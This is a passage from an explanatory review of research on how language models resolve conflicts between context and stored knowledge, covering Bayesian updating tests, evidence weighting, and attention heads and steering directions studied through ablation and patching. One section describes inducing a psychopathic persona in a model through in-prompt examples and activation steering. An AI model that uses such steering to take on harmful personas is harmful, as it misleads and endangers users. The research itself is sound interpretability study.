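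A model that is overconfident in what it already knows, as Llama 3 was in the *ClashEval* tests, would resist new information too often even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

The result also depends on how the source makes mistakes. If a second, independent source with the same reliability also names London, the probability that London is correct rises from 8 percent to about 99 percent, because two sources making independent errors would rarely name the same city. A copy of the first statement should not change the probability, although repetition made many models more likely to accept a claim. If the source names London whenever it is wrong, as a propagandist might, the probability of London is about 8 percent even for a reasoner with no stored answer, so a novel fact can deserve suspicion too.

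Bayes' rule can serve as a standard for how a reasoner ought to update its beliefs, which no experiment on a language model could refute. It can also serve as a prediction that a model's answers will at least roughly follow the formula. Or it can describe the computation itself, which implies that the network holds something like a prior and a likelihood and combines them. A model's answers could follow the formula even if the network computes them another way.

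The prediction is also easy to satisfy if researchers can choose the source's reliability after seeing the results. A model that accepts 99 percent of contradictory claims fits the formula if researchers assume it treats documents as almost never wrong, and one that rejects nearly all of them fits if they assume it treats documents as worthless evidence. A meaningful test has to fix the reliability in advance or use a few parameters to predict many results.

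### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the second approach. They studied how examples in the prompt lead a model to adopt a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and combined the examples with steering, which alters the model's internal states while it runs. Their formula is

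log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fit four constants to the model's behaviour: b is the prior log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α sets how quickly the evidence added by each further example shrinks.

The evidence term would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples, if every example consistent with the persona counted equally against the alternative. Earlier work had found that models gain less from each additional example, so the researchers reduced the exponent on N from 1 to 1 − α. For the steering term, they assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal vectors. Adding m times that direction then shifts the log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt, which is equivalent to changing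 the prior.

Converting log-odds to a probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), gives an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve. Take made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −4 + √N, and the probability of the persona is 2 percent with no examples, 12 percent with 4, 50 percent with 16 and 88 percent with 36. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 25. In general the halfway point is

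N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

A small change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore greatly change behaviour near that point and hardly matter elsewhere.

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They used five personas, up to 128 examples and 33 settings of the steering strength. They fitted the constants to the model's average behaviour at some strengths and predicted its behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted halfway points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. The pattern held about as well in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B (0.97 or 0.98). It also held in a task where the examples gave new meanings to the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96), but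 less closely for traits that the model already favoured, such as an interest in science (0.87).

This is a strong result for a formula with four constants, but it is weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning than it appears from the correlations. The probability of "Yes" relative to "No" is by construction an S-shaped function of the difference between their scores. Contributions to the residual stream add up in that difference, so anything that steadily pushes the difference in one direction will produce such a curve, whether or not it acts as a prior. The researchers also inferred b from the behaviour they were predicting instead of measuring it separately. α also departs from ideal Bayesian updating, in which the hundredth independent example should add as much to the log-odds as the first.

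Bigelow and colleagues point out limits to the formula. With very strong steering, the model's answers approached chance however many examples it had, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. The formula also fits averages better than individual answers. They did not test factual claims, and a persona that emerges over dozens of examples may not behave like a stored fact, such as a country's capital, that a single sentence contradicts, although the additive form is a natural way to think about both.

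### Whether models give evidence the right weight

The prediction is easier to test when the prompt states how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) stated the accuracy of hints about questions where chance accuracy was 25 percent. The likelihood ratio for a source that is right with probability r is then 3r/(1 − r), the same calculation as in the example of the capitals but with three wrong answers instead of 99. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should increase the shift in log-odds by about 5.9. The observed increase was 1.46 in a Qwen model and 0.40 in a Gemma model, about 25 and 7 percent of the predicted increase.

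Both models also moved towards the hinted answer when the source was right no more often than chance, and when it was right less often. A hint from a source at chance level should change nothing, and one from a worse source should make the hinted answer less likely. So the models did respond to reliability, but far too little, and part of the hint's influence seems to come simply from an answer appearing in the prompt.

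A vaguer sign of reliability also has a modest effect. Jhang (2026, *Hearsay or Fact?*) asked models how likely a statement was in an everyday scene, then asked again after adding a sentence that people had labelled as strengthening or weakening the statement. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. The prompt introduced the added sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

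All 15 combinations of model and settings moved in the expected direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. In GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, the movement fell from 25.3 points to about 20. An ideal reasoner who trusted anonymous reports less would show the same pattern. But the labels specify only the expected direction, so Jhang makes no claim about how far the models should have moved.

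In the seven combinations that Jhang examines in detail, hearsay also led to more movements in the wrong direction. Their share rose from 9 to 12 percent in GPT-6.1-Sol and from 16 to 22 percent in OLMo-2-7B. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of updates as well as making them smaller. Random variation may explain part of this increase. When Jhang repeated the same prompt, the stated probabilities changed by an average of 8 to 10 points in the two small local models and 2 points in GPT-6.1-Sol. If hearsay reduces the true movement while this variation stays the same, more answers will fall on the wrong side of the starting point by chance.

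Stated probabilities are also a crude measure because many of them are extreme. In the same seven combinations, 14 to 42 percent of the directly stated probabilities were at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent. A model that starts at 100 percent cannot go higher when it reads supporting evidence, so the test may record no update even though the evidence had some effect. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them gave fewer extreme values, but usually also reduced the movement in the right direction.

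Unlike these tests, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used known answers to establish how large an update should be. It tested biological hypotheses whose answers came from published data. A typical hypothesis was that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers showed the model up to 16 related experimental results, adding one at a time, and after each addition the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. They never included the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis.

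They measured each update as the change in the model's log-odds and compared it with how often the hypotheses proved true. If a result doubles a model's odds, the real odds should also be twice as high as after a result that leaves the model's odds unchanged. The slope of the real change against the model's change, β, is 1 when updates are the right size on average and less than 1 when they are too large. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had higher slopes but also overreacted. A version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained to state accurate probabilities had a slope of 0.89, the only one whose margin of error included 1.

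The low slopes somewhat exaggerate the overreaction, because each written probability was a single random sample and chance differences between samples look like unjustified updates. Still, the overreaction is compatible with the weak response to declared reliability in the hint experiment. A model that changes its estimate by a similar amount for good and bad evidence will change it too much when the evidence is poor.

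The stated probabilities were no better than a constant guess. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288, even though both ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three quarters of the time. Their main error was stating probabilities that were too low. This may be less of a failure than it appears, because the researchers had balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true, and a model that does not know this has good reason to doubt that a given drug affects a given gene. Telling models to start from 50 percent improved the probabilities somewhat but made the ranking worse.

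If the order of the evidence carries no information, it should not matter. Igoe and colleagues placed one compelling result at four different positions among nine neutral ones. In Qwen3 without reasoning, putting it first raised the odds by about 17 percent compared with later positions. With reasoning, the difference was about 5 percent. Claude Opus 5 favoured later positions by about 6 percent, and position had no clear effect in GPT-5.6-Sol. Some older models showed much larger effects when researchers reversed the order of two conflicting passages.

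The models had more trouble combining opposite results. The researchers paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one, then compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the separate effects. These differed by a factor of 5.7 in the odds for Qwen3 without reasoning, 1.9 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.06 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Bayes' rule requires the effects to add up only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. A reader might reasonably suspect an error in one of two otherwise identical experiments with opposite outcomes, but that would hardly justify a factor of 5.7.

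### Equal answers that respond differently

Even a correct probability may not show how strongly a model will respond to the next piece of evidence. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how often a coin lands heads. After k heads in n tosses, the ideal probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 50 percent after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the probability to 60 percent after the two tosses, but only to about 51 percent after the 40.

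Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin and then m new tosses. They measured how strongly the model's final estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (a slope a) and on the new one (a slope S). The weight is

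w = m · a/S.

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

The main comparison was between a written record of 64 tosses and a summary of it, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". An ideal observer would treat the two identically. The researchers chose cases in which the record and the summary led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, and whether it did depended on the question. The table shows how many observations the 64 tosses were worth in five of the larger models.

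| Model | Record, asked for heads in the next 100 tosses | Summary, same question | Record, asked for the chance of heads on the next toss | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

All these figures should be 64, and the largest models came no closer to it than the smallest. The ideal answers to the two questions differ only by a factor of 100, yet switching questions changed the weight of a summary about threefold in three of these models.

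The experiment also gave the models a report of the coin's probability of heads, from a source that had been accurate in 95 or 55 percent of earlier tasks. Suppose the more reliable source reports 75 percent, and 16 tosses then produce only four heads. If an inaccurate report carries no information, an ideal observer's confidence in the source's report should fall from 95 percent to about 1 percent, and its estimate of the probability of heads should drop to about 28 percent. Of the six local models, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report at the start and abandoned it once the tosses contradicted it. Llama-3.1-8B revised the reported figure when asked about the next toss, but not when asked about the next 100.

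These results count against Bayes' rule as a precise prediction, but they do not apply directly to facts such as capitals. A coin's rate of heads is unknown, so a prediction of 50 percent can rest on little evidence or a lot. The capital of Poland is a single fixed answer, and a reasoner that knows how reliable the source is can update using only the probability it already gives each answer. However, the weight language models give a source depends on its form and on the question. Two models equally confident that the capital is Warsaw could therefore respond differently to the same false sentence.

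### Whether the network computes with beliefs

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can come close to Bayesian inference when trained specifically for it, according to several studies cited in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). General-purpose language models approximate it less closely. The same paper reports earlier findings that the position of evidence affects how much weight these models give it, and that their predictions match Bayes' rule only when averaged over different orderings of the same evidence. That may be one reason the formula for personas fits averages better than single answers.

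Another test uses no outside evidence. If a reasoner draws an imagined next toss from its own predictions and updates on it, its prediction should stay the same on average, because its own guesses give it no new information. This is called the martingale property. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate it in controlled experiments with simple random data.

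Li and colleagues propose that models store an answer but no count of the evidence behind it, and estimate the weight afresh from whatever text they can look back at. Several of their experiments support this. When they prevented Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 of 64 tosses, it lost about two thirds of both the content and the weight, even though it had processed the last 16 with the earlier ones in view. Copying the internal state at the end of a long record into a short one did not transfer the long record's weight. These results are evidence against a stored count at the positions they tested, but they do not identify which parts of the network look back at the text.

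In the two models with 8 billion parameters, a steered belief also behaved differently from one based on text. Li and colleagues added a steering vector to these models once, at the last few positions of the record. This changed the prediction, but 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of steering lasted about as well as that of a real record. Bigelow and colleagues applied their steering throughout the calculation, which makes a constant shift in the log-odds more plausible. Their comparison of steering to a prior may therefore hold only while the steering continues.

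In the smaller models, it is unclear which answer would count as the belief. After a record of 64 tosses, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next word followed the observed proportion with a slope of 0.74, but its stated estimate for the next 100 tosses had a slope of only 0.02. When a source reported the rate instead, the stated estimate followed it and the next-word probability did not. The two answers would not differ in this way if the model drew both from one internal probability. The larger models were more consistent.

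Some models came much closer to the ideal when they reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether the tosses were presented as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count, so it was evidently calculating from the numbers it had written.

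## Copying from context and recall from memory inside the network

A model that answers without first reasoning in writing has to resolve any conflict between context and memory in one pass through its layers. Researchers have traced this mostly in small models, often with the capitals test. They broadly agree that copying and recall compete by adding to the scores of different answers, but they disagree about whether each attention head always has the same role.

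### One conflicting prompt, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, followed such prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The network predicts the answer at the last position, after "A:", so information about both cities has to reach that position. The researchers describe three stages:

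1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers add related information at the position of each word. The vector at "Poland" probably comes to include some of what the model has stored about the country.
2. In the early and middle layers, attention heads bring the question to the last position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("Poland").
3. From about the middle of the network onwards, attention heads bring the candidate answers. Some copy "London" from the false sentence, and others extract "Warsaw" from the positions of "Poland".

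Evidence for the third stage comes from blocking the last position's attention to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the stored answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less probable. The false sentence therefore supplies the wrong answer, but its mention of Poland also helps the model recall the right one.

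The researchers also gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a country's capital followed by a false one. It chose the true capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it now copied the name from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the country's name. A model can therefore give an answer that matches its stored knowledge without recalling it.

Recall has several parts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads that carry the country's name to the last position. One also partly converts the country into its capital, while the other strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. Chughtai and colleagues found "subject heads", which extract facts about the subject whether or not the question asks for them, and "relation heads", which promote many answers of the right type. For Poland, a subject head might raise the scores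 of "Warsaw" and "Polish", and a relation head those of "Warsaw", "Paris" and "London". Normally, only the correct answer has its score raised by both types of head. In a substitution conflict, the false answer is also a capital, so the relation heads probably raise its score too.

The last step is addition. The table gives made-up contributions to the scores of the two cities.

| Component | London | Warsaw | London minus Warsaw |
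|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies from the context | +4.0 | +0.2 | +3.8 |
| Head that recalls the capital | +0.3 | +2.1 | −1.8 |
| Feed-forward layers | +0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Head that suppresses copying | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Total | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.3 |

If London and Warsaw are the only candidates, a lead of 0.3 gives London a probability of 57 percent and Warsaw 43 percent. Doubling the output of the suppressing head would turn the lead into −0.6 and give Warsaw 65 percent, even though the memory of Warsaw would be no stronger. Removing the recall head would give London 89 percent. These calculations assume that the other contributions stay the same, but in a real network they may change, because later components work on what earlier ones have added.

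### What each method can prove

The simplest way to get figures like those in the table is the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector, or the output of one component, into word scores as if it were the final vector. This shows which words a component directly raises the scores of, but not how later layers use its output. The results can also be misleading, especially in early layers, where the network may represent information in a form that the final conversion isn't suited to.

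Researchers use ablation to test whether the answer depends on a component. They replace the component's output with zero or its average value and run the rest of the network. If the answer changes, the component mattered for that prompt. The component may still have contributed even if the answer stays the same, because other components may have compensated for the loss. The replacement value can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

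Activation patching copies a state that the network produced on a different prompt into the current run. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as a way to locate components that affect the output directly or indirectly. In Jin and colleagues' version, the second prompt has a placeholder in place of the false capital. They copy one head's output from that run into the run with "London" and hold all the other heads at their original values. They measure the head's importance for the context answer by how much of London's lead over Warsaw disappears. Holding the other heads fixed excludes effects that pass through them, so this tests one head's own contribution. The result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

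### Memory heads and context heads

Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, using 200 of the capitals prompts. The model had answered half of these from memory and half from context. They chose one head that favoured the stored answer and one that favoured the answer in the context, then multiplied the output of each of these two heads by a constant.

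Multiplying the memory head by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, raised context answers from 26 to 86 percent across all 62,992 prompts and reduced memory answers from 43 to 4 percent. The model also no longer answered from memory more often for common countries than for rare ones. The lost memory answers account for only about two thirds of the gain in context answers, because 31 percent of the original replies named neither city.

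Increasing memory answers was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised them only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since feed-forward layers hold much of the stored knowledge. The head also seems to help recall places rather than facts in general. Its weights mainly promote place names and related words, and when the researchers tested the same changes on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many fields, both memory and context answers became less common and more replies were invalid.

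*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer 96 percent of the time. Two of its 144 attention heads supplied about 70 percent of all the head contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one. These two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". They resemble the suppressing head in the table.

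Removing both heads cut true answers from 4.1 to 0.7 percent. When the researchers instead increased these heads' attention to the false word fivefold, true answers rose from 4 to 50 percent. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised true answers from 30 to 50 percent. A model can therefore give the stored answer because something has weakened copying, not only because its recall is strong.

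Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated this work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts when nothing in the context contradicted them. After removing the facts that the models did not know, they confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were far less specialised. Disabling the strongest copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. The useful heads may be more spread out in that model, or the logit lens may have failed to find them.

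Other tests by Dotsinski and colleagues show how much the original result depended on the wording of its prompts. In those prompts, the second sentence repeats the first verbatim, which encourages copying. When they replaced the second sentence with a question, GPT-2 gave the true answer half the time without any change to its attention heads, so rewording the prompt had about as much effect as the intervention. With both the question and the intervention, 94 percent of the replies that named either candidate gave the true answer. But about a third of all replies now named neither, so the true answer appeared in only 64 percent overall.

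More than half of the facts were about vehicles or electronics, whose names often include the maker, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". In those cases the model could get the true answer from the product's name without recalling anything. For GPT-2, the change to the two heads made true answers the majority in only three subject areas, including vehicles and electronics.

Jin and colleagues found groups of attention heads with opposite effects in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They ranked all the heads by importance for each source, memory and context, and examined the top 5 percent. The most likely word in a head's output tended to be the stored answer for the "memory heads" and the answer in the context for the "context heads". Unlike Ortu and colleagues, they found heads that promote the stored answer. The two accounts are compatible, since a network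 can contain both heads that promote the stored answer and heads that suppress the false one.

They then removed the heads that favored one source to make the models rely on the other. Removing context heads raised memory use on the capitals test from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, and removing memory heads raised context use from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. These figures are averages over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the prompts covered only capitals that the models knew.

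The heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for some other questions. In LLaMA2-7B, removing context heads raised memory use from 19 to 74 percent for official languages and from 31 to 91 percent for continents. In GPT-2 XL, memory use for continents rose only from 42 to 53 percent. Removing memory heads also worked when GPT-3.5 rewrote the false sentence as a longer document, raising LLaMA2-7B's context use from 4 to 73 percent. But all these questions are about geography, so the results do not rule out the specialisation that Yu and colleagues found. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of such techniques, tested this method with the number of removed heads tuned separately for each dataset and each direction.

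All three groups identified their attention heads using conflicts stated in a single false sentence. The evidence that a few heads control the outcome by suppressing the false word comes only from GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and the attempt to extend this finding to Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed.

### When a model loses what it has read

Most answers based on real documents are several sentences long, and a model may copy the first detail correctly and then add something the document does not support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied such errors in three Llama chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the data came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and short texts based on documents, in which people had marked the unsupported or contradictory statements. The documents were accurate, so the models should have followed them.

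The researchers calculated two scores for each generated word:

- The context score measures how closely the word's final vector resembles the vectors of the document words to which a head paid most attention.
- The memory score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the predicted probabilities of the next word.

In LLaMA2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores for faithful responses than for unfaithful ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be heads that copy, although the correlation was moderate (0.41). Memory scores in the later feed-forward layers were higher for unfaithful responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that copying contributes too little to unfaithful responses and recall contributes too much. They also report that the heads usually attended to the right part of the document, but that the network then mostly lost the information while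 generating the response.

The researchers tested for causation by adding noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers. This supports a causal role for these components, but the two scores are rough measures. A feed-forward layer can change the prediction to fit grammar or style without adding a stored fact. A difference that appears in 98 percent of heads may also reflect a general similarity between faithful responses and their documents, rather than what any one head does.

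The finding about late feed-forward layers also seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result that removing those layers from GPT-2 XL had little or no effect. However, the two studies used different models, and one looked at a single city name while the other looked at whole responses. A layer could also make little difference to short answers and still do harm when its output is too strong.

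Sun and colleagues combined the scores into a detector, which adds up the memory scores and subtracts the context scores:

unfaithfulness = Σ α · (memory score) − Σ β · (context score).

They fitted the weights α and β to labelled examples. On RAGTruth, the better of two versions of the detector ranked an unfaithful response above a faithful one 75 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model. The best competing method reached 71 to 81 percent, which was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers whenever the score was high also improved truthfulness somewhat, as rated by GPT-4o. The detector therefore helps identify these errors but is far from fully explaining why they happen.

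When a model knew the correct answer, its copying heads used the document more accurately and its feed-forward layers added less than in unfaithful responses. Stored knowledge that agrees with a document may therefore help a model use the document rather than compete with it. Similarly, *MemoReason* found that models reasoned better about texts with familiar names.

### Heads that change role

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) presents evidence that an attention head does not always draw on the same source, whether context or memory. If it did, researchers could identify it once and then strengthen or remove it as needed. Li, Chen and Tong tested Gemma-2b, a Google model with 26 layers, on capitals with no conflict, with one false sentence, and with a coherent paragraph that argued for the false answer.

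Removing almost any layer's attention or feed-forward component made the stored answer less probable when there was no conflict, but more probable when the context contained the persuasive paragraph. With one false sentence, the results were mixed. Removing the attention component made the stored answer more probable in all three conditions for only six layers, and removing the feed-forward component did so for only one.

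Individual heads also changed role. The researchers chose the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after one false sentence. These were memory heads by the usual definition. The table shows the effect of removing each one, in percentage points.

| Head removed | Context answer, one sentence | Stored answer, one sentence | Context answer, paragraph | Stored answer, paragraph |
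|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

When the prompt included the paragraph, removing the last two heads made the stored answer more probable, so they were acting as context heads. Li and colleagues conclude that an influential head can carry information from both context and memory at once, which they call superposition, and that its effect depends on what earlier layers have written.

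Fouilhé and colleagues describe the change in the conflict as slight and infer that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model. The practical warning is sound, but replacing one sentence with a persuasive paragraph is a considerable change to the input. The role reversals also don't require a head to switch to a different operation, because "memory" and "context" describe the head's effect on the answer. For example, a head that extracts information from mentions of Poland would support Warsaw if those mentions contained only stored facts, but could support London if earlier layers had already added the false claim there.

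A small theoretical model shows how one head could serve both purposes. Li and colleagues constructed a two-layer network in which the second layer has a single head that attends both to the answer in the context and to the subject of the stored fact. Write a_c and a_m for how strongly it attends to each, and v_c and v_m for how strongly it then promotes the context answer and the stored answer. The network gives the stored answer when

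e^(a_m) · v_m > e^(a_c) · v_c.

Suppose a_c = 2 and v_c = 1, so the right side is about 7.4. If a_m = 1.5 and v_m = 1.5, the left side is about 6.7 and the context answer wins. Raising a_m to 1.7 increases the left side to about 8.2, so the stored answer wins. The head and its weights are the same in both cases. The researchers also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of the network. The proof shows that superposition is possible, but not how common it is in large models.

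Interventions are difficult to combine when a head's role depends on earlier layers. Li and colleagues tried to restore a model's stored answer when a persuasive paragraph contradicted it. Removing the best single head raised the answer's probability from 3 to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent. The two-layer network suggests a reason. Its second head can copy only if the first has marked which word to copy, so removing only the first head turns the second into a recall head. A method that labels both as context heads removes both, so it also removes the recall the second head would have done.

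The proposed solution, Just Run Twice (JuICE), first uses only four examples to select a few heads that, when scaled, have the desired effect in every type of conflict. The model then processes each prompt twice. The first run is normal and saves the selected heads' outputs. The second run adds copies of those outputs, scaled by a positive factor for some heads and a negative factor for others. Because the copies come from the normal run, they reflect what the heads do without any intervention.

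The table shows Gemma-2b's average accuracy in giving the true answer on six kinds of fact, from capitals to the founders of companies.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Removing heads, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Selected heads, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
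| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The second run added about 16 points with one false sentence and 21 with a paragraph. JuICE selected its heads using only capital cities, so its success with athletes, authors and companies is better evidence that it generalizes than the earlier geography tests were. It also worked when the model had to follow the context instead of its memory. On five sets of questions of this kind, average accuracy in three models rose from between 35 and 45 percent to about 66 percent. However, the researchers chose the direction in each case, and the method does not determine which source is right.

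JuICE works only because some heads have a consistent effect across the conflicts tested, so the role changes described as superposition are common among influential heads but not universal. The study tested six models with at most about 8 billion parameters each, and the detailed evidence of heads changing role comes from one of them.

Pham and colleagues studied contradictions between two stored facts and likewise found no heads that resolve conflicts in general. Their interventions also worked less well on real facts. When they replaced the output of one late attention layer in GPT-2 XL with the output from a copy trained without the contradiction, the answer changed in 21 percent of cases about invented people but only 9 percent of cases about real facts. Other researchers look for a single direction in the residual stream that determines whether the model uses context or memory. Such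 a direction need not depend on any particular head.

### Neurons that may restrain copying

Feed-forward layers consist of thousands of small units called neurons. Earlier work had identified a few "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which change how confident a model is in its prediction but hardly change its ranking of the possible words. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons also restrain copying from the context. They gave five models, with up to 8 billion parameters, prompts that stated a false sentence and then began to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of".

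The researchers replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average value and counted how often the source of the answer changed among memory, context and neither. In Phi-1.5, replacing the activity of 12 of the last layer's 8,192 neurons had a larger effect than the same change had for 99 percent of random sets of 12. But the source changed in only 1.0 percent of cases, and in 0.1 to 0.5 percent in the other four models.

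Many of these changes also did not replace an answer from memory. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent of the replies that had matched neither source switched to the context answer, compared with about 0.2 percent for random neurons. Only 0.5 percent of memory answers switched to the context answer, fewer than the 0.9 percent for random neurons. In Mistral-7B, the clearest exception, 2.2 percent of memory answers switched, compared with 0.6 percent for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, but these figures support at most a slight influence.

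We would expect these neurons to have a slight influence, because they mostly widen or narrow the spread of the word scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number cannot change which is highest. The neurons could change the answer only through their small direct effects on individual words, when two answers are almost tied.

The size of the effect also depended heavily on the replacement value. In Llama-3-8B, the answer's source switched between context and memory in 0.5 percent of cases when the neurons were set to their average activity, and in 99.5 percent when they were set to unusually high values. Values that high probably disrupted the network, so the second result is weak evidence of what the neurons do in normal use.

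## An internal direction that switches between context and memory

Competition between copying and recall could be enough to settle a conflict. But the network could also compute a separate setting, before retrieving either answer, that controls which source later layers use. Researchers could then change the model's choice by changing this setting, without altering either answer.

In *Three Regimes*, telling models to use their own knowledge reversed most of their answers, although the instruction mentioned no particular fact. This gives some reason to expect an internal setting that controls whether a model relies on context or memory. The network has to carry the instruction to where it produces the answer, and it could use the same signal for every kind of question. Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) searched for this signal in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* and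 found a single direction in the residual stream that can switch models from three families between context and memory.

### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

Minder and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that shared a passage and a question. One prompt in each pair included an instruction to consider only the context, and the other included an instruction to ignore it. If the passage states that London is the capital of France, the correct answer is London for the first prompt and Paris for the second. Any difference between the network's internal states in the two runs must come from the instruction. Most of the passages were paragraphs that a language model had written to support false answers, covering 23 kinds of fact.

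They scored the models by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers both prompts correctly. A model that always follows the passage would get half of the prompts right, but its pair accuracy would be zero.

With the instruction alone, pair accuracy was 45 percent for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, 44 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 11 percent for Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning the attention weights on 2,048 examples raised these figures to 95, 84 and 92 percent. The fine-tuned Llama scored 92 percent on questions that required an extra reasoning step, but only 53 percent on arithmetic. In one arithmetic example, the context includes the statement 5 = 9 and the question is (5 + 1) / 2, so the answer is 5 if the model uses the context and 3 if it uses its memory. The models did better when the context gave the final answer than when it changed a number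 needed to work it out.

### Which layers bring in the instruction and the answers

To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the outputs of attention layers, at the last position of the prompt, from a source run into a target run. Three kinds of prompt pair separated three pieces of information:

- For the instruction, the two prompts differed only in whether to follow or ignore the context.
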